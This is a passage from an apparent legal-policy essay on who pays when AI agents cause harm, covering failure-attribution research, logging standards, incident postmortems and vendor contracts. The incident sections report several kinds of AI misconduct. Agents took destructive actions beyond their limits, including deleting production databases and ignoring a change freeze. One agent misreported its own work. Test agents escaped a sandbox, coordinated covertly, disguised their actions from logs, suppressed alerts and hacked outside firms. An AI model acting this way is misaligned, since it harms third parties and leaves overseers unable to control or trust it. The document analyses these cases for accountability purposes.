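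American federal judges consider a technical method's known error rate when deciding whether a jury may hear about it. If a tool identified vendor B's agent as the cause, and such tools were wrong about a third of the time, vendor B's lawyers could easily argue for excluding its finding. The tools are more useful for helping investigators decide where to look. On a separate set of 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the right step in its top three 78% of the time.

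Human experts would do better, but not always well enough. When two annotators independently reviewed the same LongRCA failure, they agreed on the responsible role in 66.1% of comparisons and on the exact step in only 40.3%. The annotators were computer science students who followed the same rules and weren't working for a client. Experts hired by opposing sides in a lawsuit would probably agree less.

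*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from such disagreements. Its three experts disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, which the paper attributes to many failures having several defensible causes. It argues that models score badly partly because benchmarks accept only one answer. Courts don't need a single cause either, since the wrong record and the missing approval can both make someone liable. The disagreement is a bigger problem when a court has to assign each cause a share of the responsibility, such as 30% for one and 50% for the other.

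Some of the disagreement is about rules rather than facts. Who&When labels the earliest decisive error as the cause, so vendor B's wrong record would count as the cause of the wreck. Chen and colleagues instead assign the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the error and missed it. Under their rule, if the operations agent was supposed to check machine numbers, the label would move from vendor B to the manufacturer, even though the log is the same. A program trained on either benchmark would apply that benchmark's rule, and a judge who saw its output in court might mistake the choice of rule for a finding about causation.

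Human investigation is affordable for a large claim. The Who&When experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or roughly 27 minutes each, and the cost of that time is trivial next to $10 million. An engineer could read the ten-action log in an afternoon, compare the machine numbers and find the mix-up without any special tool. Automation matters more for a $500 loss spread over thousands of actions, where nobody will pay an expert. The court also mainly needs to know which company was responsible, which is easier than finding the exact step. But the benchmarks use logs that researchers assembled for the purpose, while a court may get three incomplete logs from three companies, each hoping to blame the others.

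### The agent's own account

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but the reason they write may not be the real one. The operations agent might have written that it was clearing the hold because the part was new. That explanation would suit the manufacturer, because it would link the decision to vendor B's record. But the agent might have cleared the hold whatever the record contained, for instance because its training on hurried maintenance tickets had made it quick to restart machines.

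In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used the hints mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These rates may not apply to newer models, but the experiment shows that plausible reasoning can leave out what drove an answer. Zheng and colleagues found a related gap between the information small open-weight models hold and what they write. For one of these models, a simple classifier that read its internal activity found the failing step in 47.6% of the generated cases, while the best prompting method found it in only 14.3%.

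Agents' reports of what they have done are unreliable too. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, stored files and the ability to run commands. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Rahman and colleagues found fabricated results in some runs that had passed their final check. If the operations agent reports that it verified the part number, investigators should look for a record of the database query.

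Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. It may show that the agent had the wrong machine number in its input, or suggest an explanation that investigators can test. They could replay the task 200 times with the wrong record and 200 times with the right one. If the agent clears the hold 190 times with the wrong record and 3 times with the right one, the record was the main cause, whatever the agent wrote. If it clears the hold 190 times with either record, vendor B has a good defence.

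A replay needs the same software that was running at the time of the accident. The manufacturer can keep a copy of lab C's open-weight model, but vendor B may have updated its agent since then. Even when a replay is possible, it may help only a little. When Chen and colleagues let their tool re-run failed tasks, its accuracy at identifying the step at fault rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Standards for identity and logging

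An investigator first has to know that an agent acted at all. At the factory, the operations agent used an old account that belonged to a scheduling tool, so the log might show that the scheduling tool cleared the hold. NIST, the US standards body, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues report that the initiative's priorities include agents' identity, authorisation and security. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

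Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. It gives each task an identifier that programs can pass on with every request. The ten-action log lacked such an identifier. A task can be traced across companies only if each company passes the identifier on. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI models have also left prompts and outputs out of the record by default, because they can contain private data. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this omission could make the cause much harder to find.

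Delegation credentials are signed tokens that state who authorised an agent and what it may do. A 2020 internet standard for exchanging access tokens already lets a token list the earlier parties in a chain, and researchers have proposed tokens designed for AI agents. With such a token, the log could have shown that the manager authorised maintenance planning and that nobody authorised the agent to use the old account. *Auditable Agents* points out that these tokens cover the authorisation but not what the agent does afterwards.

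The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, along with the Act's other high-risk rules. The Act doesn't specify what to record when one agent hands work to another, so a firm might comply while logging only the last caller.

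The United States has no general law that requires firms to log what their agents do, although some industries have their own record-keeping rules. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and a federal court can penalise it for losing them, but that duty doesn't require it to create records. A firm that never logged its agents' handovers may therefore be safer than one that logged them and deleted the files. Yao's proposal to count missing logs against whoever controlled the logging would remove that advantage.

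### Inferring fault from the event

Anat Lior argues that a court can infer fault from the circumstances, which would spare victims much of this reconstruction. The argument rests on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not prove what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that the accident itself was evidence of negligence, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses if people take care. The doctrine traditionally requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm.

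The customers could argue that production lines are not normally wrecked during maintenance unless somebody was careless. The manufacturer controlled the line, so the inference that it was careless is fairly strong. The inference is weaker against vendors A and B, which each controlled only one agent.

*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a California case, suggests a way around the problem of control. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it. The state's highest court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, and left each to explain what had happened. The same inference would help the customers, since only the companies hold the logs. But a surgical team looks after one patient together, while vendor B may never have heard of vendor A, and Lab C had no control over the line.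 Courts have also been reluctant to extend the case much further.

American product liability law already allows an inference much like the one in the AI LEAD Act, unless other causes fully explain the harm. That inference would help the customers against vendor B, provided the log records which machine vendor B's agent was asked about.

Inference helps victims get paid, but a court can't use it to decide whether vendor B owes 20% or 40%. It would therefore work well with a rule that makes one party pay first, because the customers could recover on an inference and the companies could argue over the logs afterwards.

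Researchers could test how far courts can rely on those logs. They would run chains built from several companies' agents until failures arose naturally, then give separate teams of investigators only the logs that firms normally keep. The researchers would then replay each failure many times with one suspected error corrected, to see which corrections prevented the harm. If the teams usually named the same companies and the replays confirmed their findings, courts could divide losses by fault with some confidence. If the teams agreed only when they had complete logs, the law should require complete logs. If they disagreed even then, better records would not be enough, and legislators would have a strong reason to decide in advance which party pays or how the loss is shared.

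## Who could have prevented it? What incident reports show

Herbosch's case for holding developers answerable assumes that they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Since 2025, several companies have had to explain how agents deleted data or broke into other companies' systems. Their postmortems offer a way to check Herbosch's assumption, since they usually describe which safeguards failed and who controlled them.

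Almost any precaution looks easy after an accident, so the best evidence is about what a company knew beforehand and how little effort or money it would have needed to act on it.

### Agents that harmed the firm using them

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of these companies cannot operate without it. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When it ran into an obstacle, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, "entirely on its own initiative", according to Crane in a press report collected by the AI Incident Database. The deletion took nine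 seconds and erased both the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

Crane blamed Railway more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway let a single command destroy a volume without confirmation. It kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and its access tokens let the agent reach the live system from staging. Railway had also been promoting coding agents to its customers, so they could reasonably expect it to have prepared for agents' mistakes.

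Crane's argument is good, because a confirmation step at Railway would have protected all of Railway's customers. But he had to answer to his own customers, which gave him a reason to stress his suppliers' mistakes. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data with another provider, an old precaution that works whether a person, a program or a fire destroys the original.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as the alleged developers and PocketOS as the deployer. It includes Railway's service among the systems involved but doesn't assign Railway itself a role. A liability rule that covered only developers and deployers would also have no category for Railway.

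PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Crane's post drew 4.5 million views and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion of it. Until then, PocketOS and the rental companies bore the disruption. A firm whose post drew less attention might have waited longer for help.

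A similar deletion in July 2025 involved fewer companies. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, and Replit also hosted his data. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and offered a refund. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

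Lemkin relied on an instruction because Replit gave him no way to set a hard limit. Replit could have built that limit once for all its users, so it could have prevented the harm much more easily than he could.

Amazon both built and used the agent involved in its incident. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, which interrupted a cost-tracking service in part of China for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Afterwards it required a second person to review access to live systems.

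*The Information* reported in March 2026 that a Meta employee had asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on a company forum without the employee's approval. The answer was wrong, and after somebody followed it, engineers had access for about two hours to company and user data they were not cleared to see. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and that the engineer could have avoided the problem by checking the advice.

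PocketOS, which had bought its tools, blamed a supplier. Amazon and Meta each blamed an employee for incidents involving tools the company had built itself, and Elish's moral crumple zone fits these two cases fairly well. An engineer could have stopped either incident, but the company decided how much access an engineer could pass to an agent and whether one person's mistake could expose so much data. Amazon's remedy was a rule for everybody, which suggests that the problem was wider than one careless user.

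### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had no part in using them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no direct internet access, and got out through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied their software packages. In its August technical report, OpenAI says they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

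The timeline in OpenAI's report contains several earlier chances to stop:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew of.
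- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI would have lost little more than time by pausing the June run. But the pause alone might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later used a different flaw in a different run. It would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to find out what the agents were doing. OpenAI's decision to resume two days after discovering the takeover is harder to defend.

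OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board or why it mattered at the time. But one team had seen it in May, and responders had connected it to the test in June. The factory's teams had left a similar gap between them.

The test also pushed agents towards cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had acknowledged that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have removed them, but a test for stronger models needs some tasks that earlier models failed. Letting agents report a task as impossible without penalty might have been a better precaution.

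OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. When it restored the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex, in preliminary experiments after the attack, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. Some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks hacking, would have hidden how well the models could hack. But an instruction to attack only the assigned target need not do that, so OpenAI could probably have kept at least that instruction.

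As the model developer, OpenAI might have prevented the attack through better training, even with a flawed sandbox. In its review, OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the relevant training runs and that the research model had sometimes been rewarded for probing systems it was not supposed to touch. But better training would have taken much more work than pausing a test, and OpenAI found some of these patterns only in hindsight.

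### A chain of delegation that nobody set up

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

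One agent became an orchestrator. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the message board, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agent runs that the researchers picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. No person chose these sub-agents or approved their tasks. A rule that makes someone answerable for an agent's sub-agents therefore has to cover those the agent recruits without permission.

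The agents' written reasoning also shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because they wrongly assumed it would check how they had obtained each answer. The difference matters for prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the motive of agents that were looking for the scoring code.

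The investigation adds to the doubts about logs. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two findings may concern different records, so a court would need to know which record it had.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The review did not cover earlier training or OpenAI's handling of its own investigation.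 The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but gives outsiders little evidence of why staff let the June run continue.

### The lawsuits over the attack

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

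OpenAI's timeline mostly supports Bonta on this point. By 5 July, responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal server, and another team had already seen agents reach the internet. In May, agents in unrelated runs had used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, although OpenAI may have learned this only later. OpenAI could have foreseen that another escape could harm an outsider, even if it could not predict the exact flaw.

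The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but if every major lab had identified the problem, it is harder to call the attack unexpected.

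The two sides differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an alarm on 19 July, followed by its own investigation and a call to Hugging Face the next day. That alarm concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had published news of the intrusion on 16 July, and KQED reports that the company had detected and stopped the attack on its own. On either account, OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

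California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It wants court orders, the surrender of related profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would come to $400,000, and the orders and surrendered profits would matter far more than the penalties. A court could reach a much higher count, for instance by counting each person OpenAI misled.

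A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI in September. The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, and cites AB 316 to prevent the company from arguing that the agents acted autonomously (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

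The computer crime provision LASST quotes applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system, or causes access to it, without permission. AB 316 removes one excuse but does not prove knowledge, and Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. LASST could point to the earlier warnings, but a company can carelessly ignore warnings without knowing what will happen.

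Hugging Face, which had to handle its own clean-up, is not a plaintiff in either case. OpenAI trained the models, built the agents and ran them, so neither case will show how a court would divide responsibility among separate companies.

OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, removed the package server from the test environment and tightened its network controls. It also expanded automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. That rule would have changed the decision on 27 June if the alarm had counted as severe. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its internal agents could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off, so the monitoring may be less dependable.

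### One open connection and several AI labs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

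Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. An outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests, and Anthropic blamed the error on a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Neither had noticed the open connection. Anthropic says both could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the logs in real time or read the transcripts more carefully. It doesn't say which company was supposed to close the connection.

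In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular refers to "our evaluation environments" and says that internet access was "unintentionally made available". It later attributed the incidents to "human oversight" in a postmortem, according to Johnson (2026) in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular therefore appears to have been mainly responsible for the faulty setting, and Anthropic for relying on it without checking.

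Irregular could also have prevented the break-ins most easily. Tests it ran for OpenAI and Meta had led to break-ins too, and Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson called the three companies' incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". One check at Irregular could have protected all three labs, whereas each lab would have had to find the fault separately. Vendor B is in a similar position if it sells its parts-records agent to a hundred factories.

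However, Irregular argues that models need internet access for a full test of their hacking skills, so closing every connection would make such a test incomplete. Where that is true, the precaution is a controlled connection that somebody monitors.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, after replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the package, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly.

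The revision is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest. The July report had compared Anthropic's incidents favourably with OpenAI's. A court that relied on that report would have put too much blame on the test environment. Anthropic says it had relied too much on the models' own account of what they believed.

Better models would have reduced the danger but not removed it. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training, and its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

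Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It has set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic was also helping to repair the damage at the affected organisations it had reached. By July it had reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

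### Counting the failed safeguards

The table sorts the failures by role, so one company can appear more than once in the same row. It treats Anthropic's four incidents as one case because they had the same cause, and counts Irregular and JFrog, the maker of OpenAI's package server, as infrastructure providers. The last column is a judgement about which safeguard would have been easiest to put in place, given what the parties knew or could easily have checked.

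| Case | Deployer | Agent's builder | Model developer | Infrastructure provider | Cheapest safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No recent separate backup | No forced approval for deletion | Model deleted data on a guess | No confirmation, backups beside live data | Infrastructure provider's |
| Replit | None apparent | No enforceable freeze | Model ignored an instruction | Test and live data together | Infrastructure provider's |
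| Amazon | Excessive access, no second reviewer | None apparent | Unclear | None apparent | Deployer's |
| Meta | Nobody checked the advice | Agent could post without approval | Unclear | None apparent | Deployer's |
| OpenAI | Tests continued after warnings | No clear limits, possibly impossible tasks | Training rewarded cheating | Unknown flaws in the package server | Deployer's |
| Anthropic | Nobody verified the isolation | Prompt set no limits on targets | Model reasoned with bias and acted recklessly | Open internet connection | Infrastructure provider's |
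| **Cases with a failure** | **5 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **Deployer 3, infrastructure provider 3** |

The first four counts barely distinguish the roles. In most cases, nearly everyone had a safeguard that failed, which supports the view that responsibility should follow control. Some entries are debatable. For example, JFrog did not know about the flaws in its server, and leaving it out would reduce the infrastructure providers' count to three.

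Fewer parties could have added the easiest safeguards, which were all up to whoever controlled access. These safeguards limited what an agent could reach or made a person review any irreversible or dangerous action before it went ahead. At Meta, requiring approval before posting would also have been easy, but the employee might have approved the wrong answer. A second check before exposing the data would have caught the mistake wherever it came from.

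A better model was not the cheapest way to prevent the accident in any of the six cases. This counts only partly against Herbosch's assumption about developers, because a confirmation step at Railway protects Railway's customers, while a safer model protects everyone who uses it, including firms with poor safeguards. An improvement that costs far too much to justify by one incident may be worth paying for if it prevents thousands.

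The count by role also makes responsibility look more scattered than it was, because some companies filled several roles. Replit was both builder and host, Amazon and Meta used agents they had made, and OpenAI filled nearly every role. The PocketOS and Anthropic cases are the only ones in which important safeguards clearly failed at separate companies that had chosen to work together.

### The incidents that nobody published

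Six cases are too few to estimate how often each kind of safeguard fails, and they are not a fair sample. Companies tend to explain an accident publicly when it is dramatic or somebody else has already revealed it. An approval step that stops a bad deletion leaves nothing to report, so postmortems can show which safeguards failed but not how often they work.

There may be many unpublished incidents. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of its losses of control. State attorneys general had asked OpenAI in August for records of any earlier intrusion by its agents (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Irregular declined to say whether the same fault had affected other clients. METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root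 cause investigations*.

Even a company that wants to find its incidents can miss them. Anthropic's first search overlooked the January case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found nothing else as serious. A manufacturer with a small IT department could not search on that scale, and might never learn that its agent had damaged another firm's data.

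The cases offer the least evidence about chains that cross company lines, because none involved one vendor's agent handing a task to another vendor's agent. PocketOS had several suppliers but a single agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face delegated to each other extensively, but all belonged to OpenAI. The nearest match to vendor B's false record is the wrong answer at Meta, but there a person, rather than another agent, accepted the answer without checking it. There are still only arguments, not evidence, about whether the vendor or the deployer could more easily catch a false record passed between two agents.

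METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. Its proposal focuses on why agents misbehave and how training produced the behaviour. To find out who could have prevented the harm, investigators would also need the staff's messages and decisions from before the accident, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue.

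## Does the cost reach the companies that could have prevented the harm?

One confirmation step at Railway might have saved PocketOS's data, and a mandatory machine number at vendor B might have saved the production line. A rule that makes the deploying firm pay for such accidents can still push suppliers to add these safeguards, as long as the firm can recover its money from them. If it can't, the victims get paid but the supplier bears none of the cost, though it may lose a customer. Whether the firm can recover its money depends mostly on the contracts between the companies.

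### What the standard contracts promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, a business gets the models "as is", with no warranty that their output is accurate. The customer has to decide whether an output needs human review before use. Anthropic caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and accepts no liability for lost profits, production or data.

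These limits apply to negligence and product liability claims as well as to breach of contract. Without them, the manufacturer could have sued a supplier in tort for physical damage to its line, which the economic-loss rule does not bar.

OpenAI's business agreement is slightly more generous. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI warrants that its services will work broadly as its documentation describes, and its liability cap of 12 months' payments doesn't apply if it was grossly negligent. The January 2026 version also has a 12-month cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. Google's cap for its Gemini models is based on the same period, but Google can choose to supply the service again instead of paying, according to a clause in ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap*.

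Companies that sell finished agents use similar terms. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* covers the coding agent in the PocketOS case, Cursor, which Anysphere has since renamed Grok Build. Cognition AI's *Master Services Agreement* (2026) covers Devin, another coding agent.

| Company | Version | Promise about performance | General cap | Does the cap apply to gross negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
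| Anthropic | Online in November 2026 | None | 12 months' fees | Yes, as far as the law allows |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | Works materially as documented | 12 months' payments | No |
| Anysphere | Online in December 2026 | Works substantially as documented | 12 months' payments | No |
| Cognition AI | June 2026 | None | 12 months' payments, doubled for data breaches and indemnities | No |

The cap matters only if the contract lets the customer claim for that kind of loss. Anysphere's terms exclude claims for lost data, even when gross negligence lifts the cap. They also require customers to keep their own backups, and customers who let the agent run code without review accept all the risks of doing so. If these terms had governed PocketOS's use of Cursor in April, PocketOS would have had almost no claim against Anysphere for the deleted database.

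Some vendors now have terms that specifically cover agents' actions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for oversight that suits the task. The hosting company Vercel changed its terms in June to clarify "shared responsibility" when an AI may have acted on a customer's account (*Updates to Legal Terms*, 2026). ConductAtlas' *AI Functionality User Responsibility and Legal Binding* summarises one of Vercel's clauses as binding customers to whatever agents do under their accounts, including other companies' agents, which makes the sharing look rather one-sided.

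The limits can be much lower than a year's fees. For preview features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services. One version of GitLab's *AI Functionality Terms* excludes liability for anything an agent does while using a model the customer supplied. If a court refused to enforce that exclusion, GitLab would owe at most $1,000. The manufacturer would face a similar exclusion and cap if it ran lab C's model inside a vendor's agent software on terms like these.

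### Who covers claims from outsiders

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. All four companies in the table promise to defend customers against claims that the product infringes intellectual property, but none offers a general indemnity for physical damage or injury. These clauses would therefore not help a manufacturer facing a claim over wrecked goods.

The customer's promises to the vendor can be wider. OpenAI's customers must cover outsiders' claims against it related to applications they build on its models, and the agreement's general cap on liability doesn't apply to indemnities. If vendor B built its parts-records agent on an OpenAI model and the owners of the wrecked goods sued OpenAI, vendor B could have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages, without limit. Anthropic requires less. Its customers mainly cover claims about their data or about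 use that breaks Anthropic's rules, and neither side has to cover claims arising from the other's fraud, breach of contract or violation of law.

When a vendor's terms ban dangerous uses, a customer whose use leads to an accident may have breached the contract. Cognition forbids using its services where a failure could lead to injury, and accepts no liability for such uses. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended its restrictions on high-risk activities to "AI Agents", according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. If vendor A had a ban like Cognition's, the manufacturer would break it by letting the orchestrating agent start a production line.

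That could reverse the outcome for the injured worker. In many American states, a supplier that has compensated a worker cannot recover a share from the employer, but most states make an exception if the employer agreed in writing to indemnify the supplier. Cognition's customers agree to indemnify it for unauthorised use, up to twice their annual payments. On those terms, vendor A could recover up to $800,000 from the manufacturer on a contract worth $400,000 a year, or more if the manufacturer had been grossly negligent.

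### How common these terms are

A March 2025 Stanford Law School article reported that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims and 17% warranted that the product would work as documented. The figures came from contracts in the database of TermScout, a contract-analysis company, so they may not represent vendors that sell agents to factories.

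ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* gives a wider but rougher count. ConductAtlas used software to search the terms of 352 online platforms and found such an exclusion in 292 of them, or 83%. Many of those platforms don't sell AI, so AI vendors seem to have carried over the software industry's usual terms. Those terms make more sense for software whose failure means a missing report than for software that can start a machine.

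### Licences for open-weight models

A firm that downloads a model usually gets even less. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence. Both are ordinary open-source software licences that provide the model "as is" and exclude liability for damages, although Apache 2.0 makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Even if liability were capped at the fees paid instead of excluded, the manufacturer would recover nothing, because it paid lab C no fees.

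Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 also requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. Under those terms, if the owners of the wrecked goods sued lab C and won, lab C could recover the money from the manufacturer. The free model might then cost the manufacturer more than a paid one whose developer didn't require an indemnity.

The manufacturer could buy the model through a hosting company that offers a warranty, or pay a specialist to test and support it. Apache 2.0 expressly allows such companies to sell their own warranties. The manufacturer could then claim against that company, but only up to its liability cap, and the cost would reach lab C only if the company could recover it from the lab.

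### How much of the $10 million comes back

In the version where the manufacturer bears the loss itself, suppose vendor A's contract caps its liability at 12 months' fees, which were $400,000. Vendor B's contract has no cap, but vendor B is bankrupt. After vendor B repays its bank, $600,000 remains for the manufacturer, which claims $10 million, and the other creditors, who claim $2 million. The manufacturer therefore gets five-sixths of the remaining money, or $500,000. Lab C's licence excludes all liability.

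| Supplier | Most the manufacturer can recover | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | $400,000 | The cap |
| Vendor B | $500,000 | Bankruptcy |
| Lab C | $0 | The licence |
| **All suppliers** | **$900,000** | |

The manufacturer therefore bears at least $9.1 million, or 91% of the loss, unless vendor B has insurance or the manufacturer proves something like gross negligence.

Even $900,000 is an optimistic estimate. Vendor A is liable only if it broke a promise or a duty, and it may have done neither if its agent passed on the task correctly. If $4 million of the loss is lost production, both vendors' contracts may exclude liability for it. A cap in vendor B's contract would also reduce the manufacturer's share of what is left in the bankruptcy. With a cap of $50,000, the manufacturer's claim would be only $50,000 out of a total of $2.05 million, and it would receive about $14,600.

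The accident itself can also make a vendor insolvent. If vendor B's agent made the same mistake at twenty factories, all twenty would claim against the same $600,000. A small vendor's uncapped promise to pay would then be worth little, and a buyer might do better with one capped at $2 million but backed by an insurer or a bank guarantee.

### Why it matters whom the victim sues

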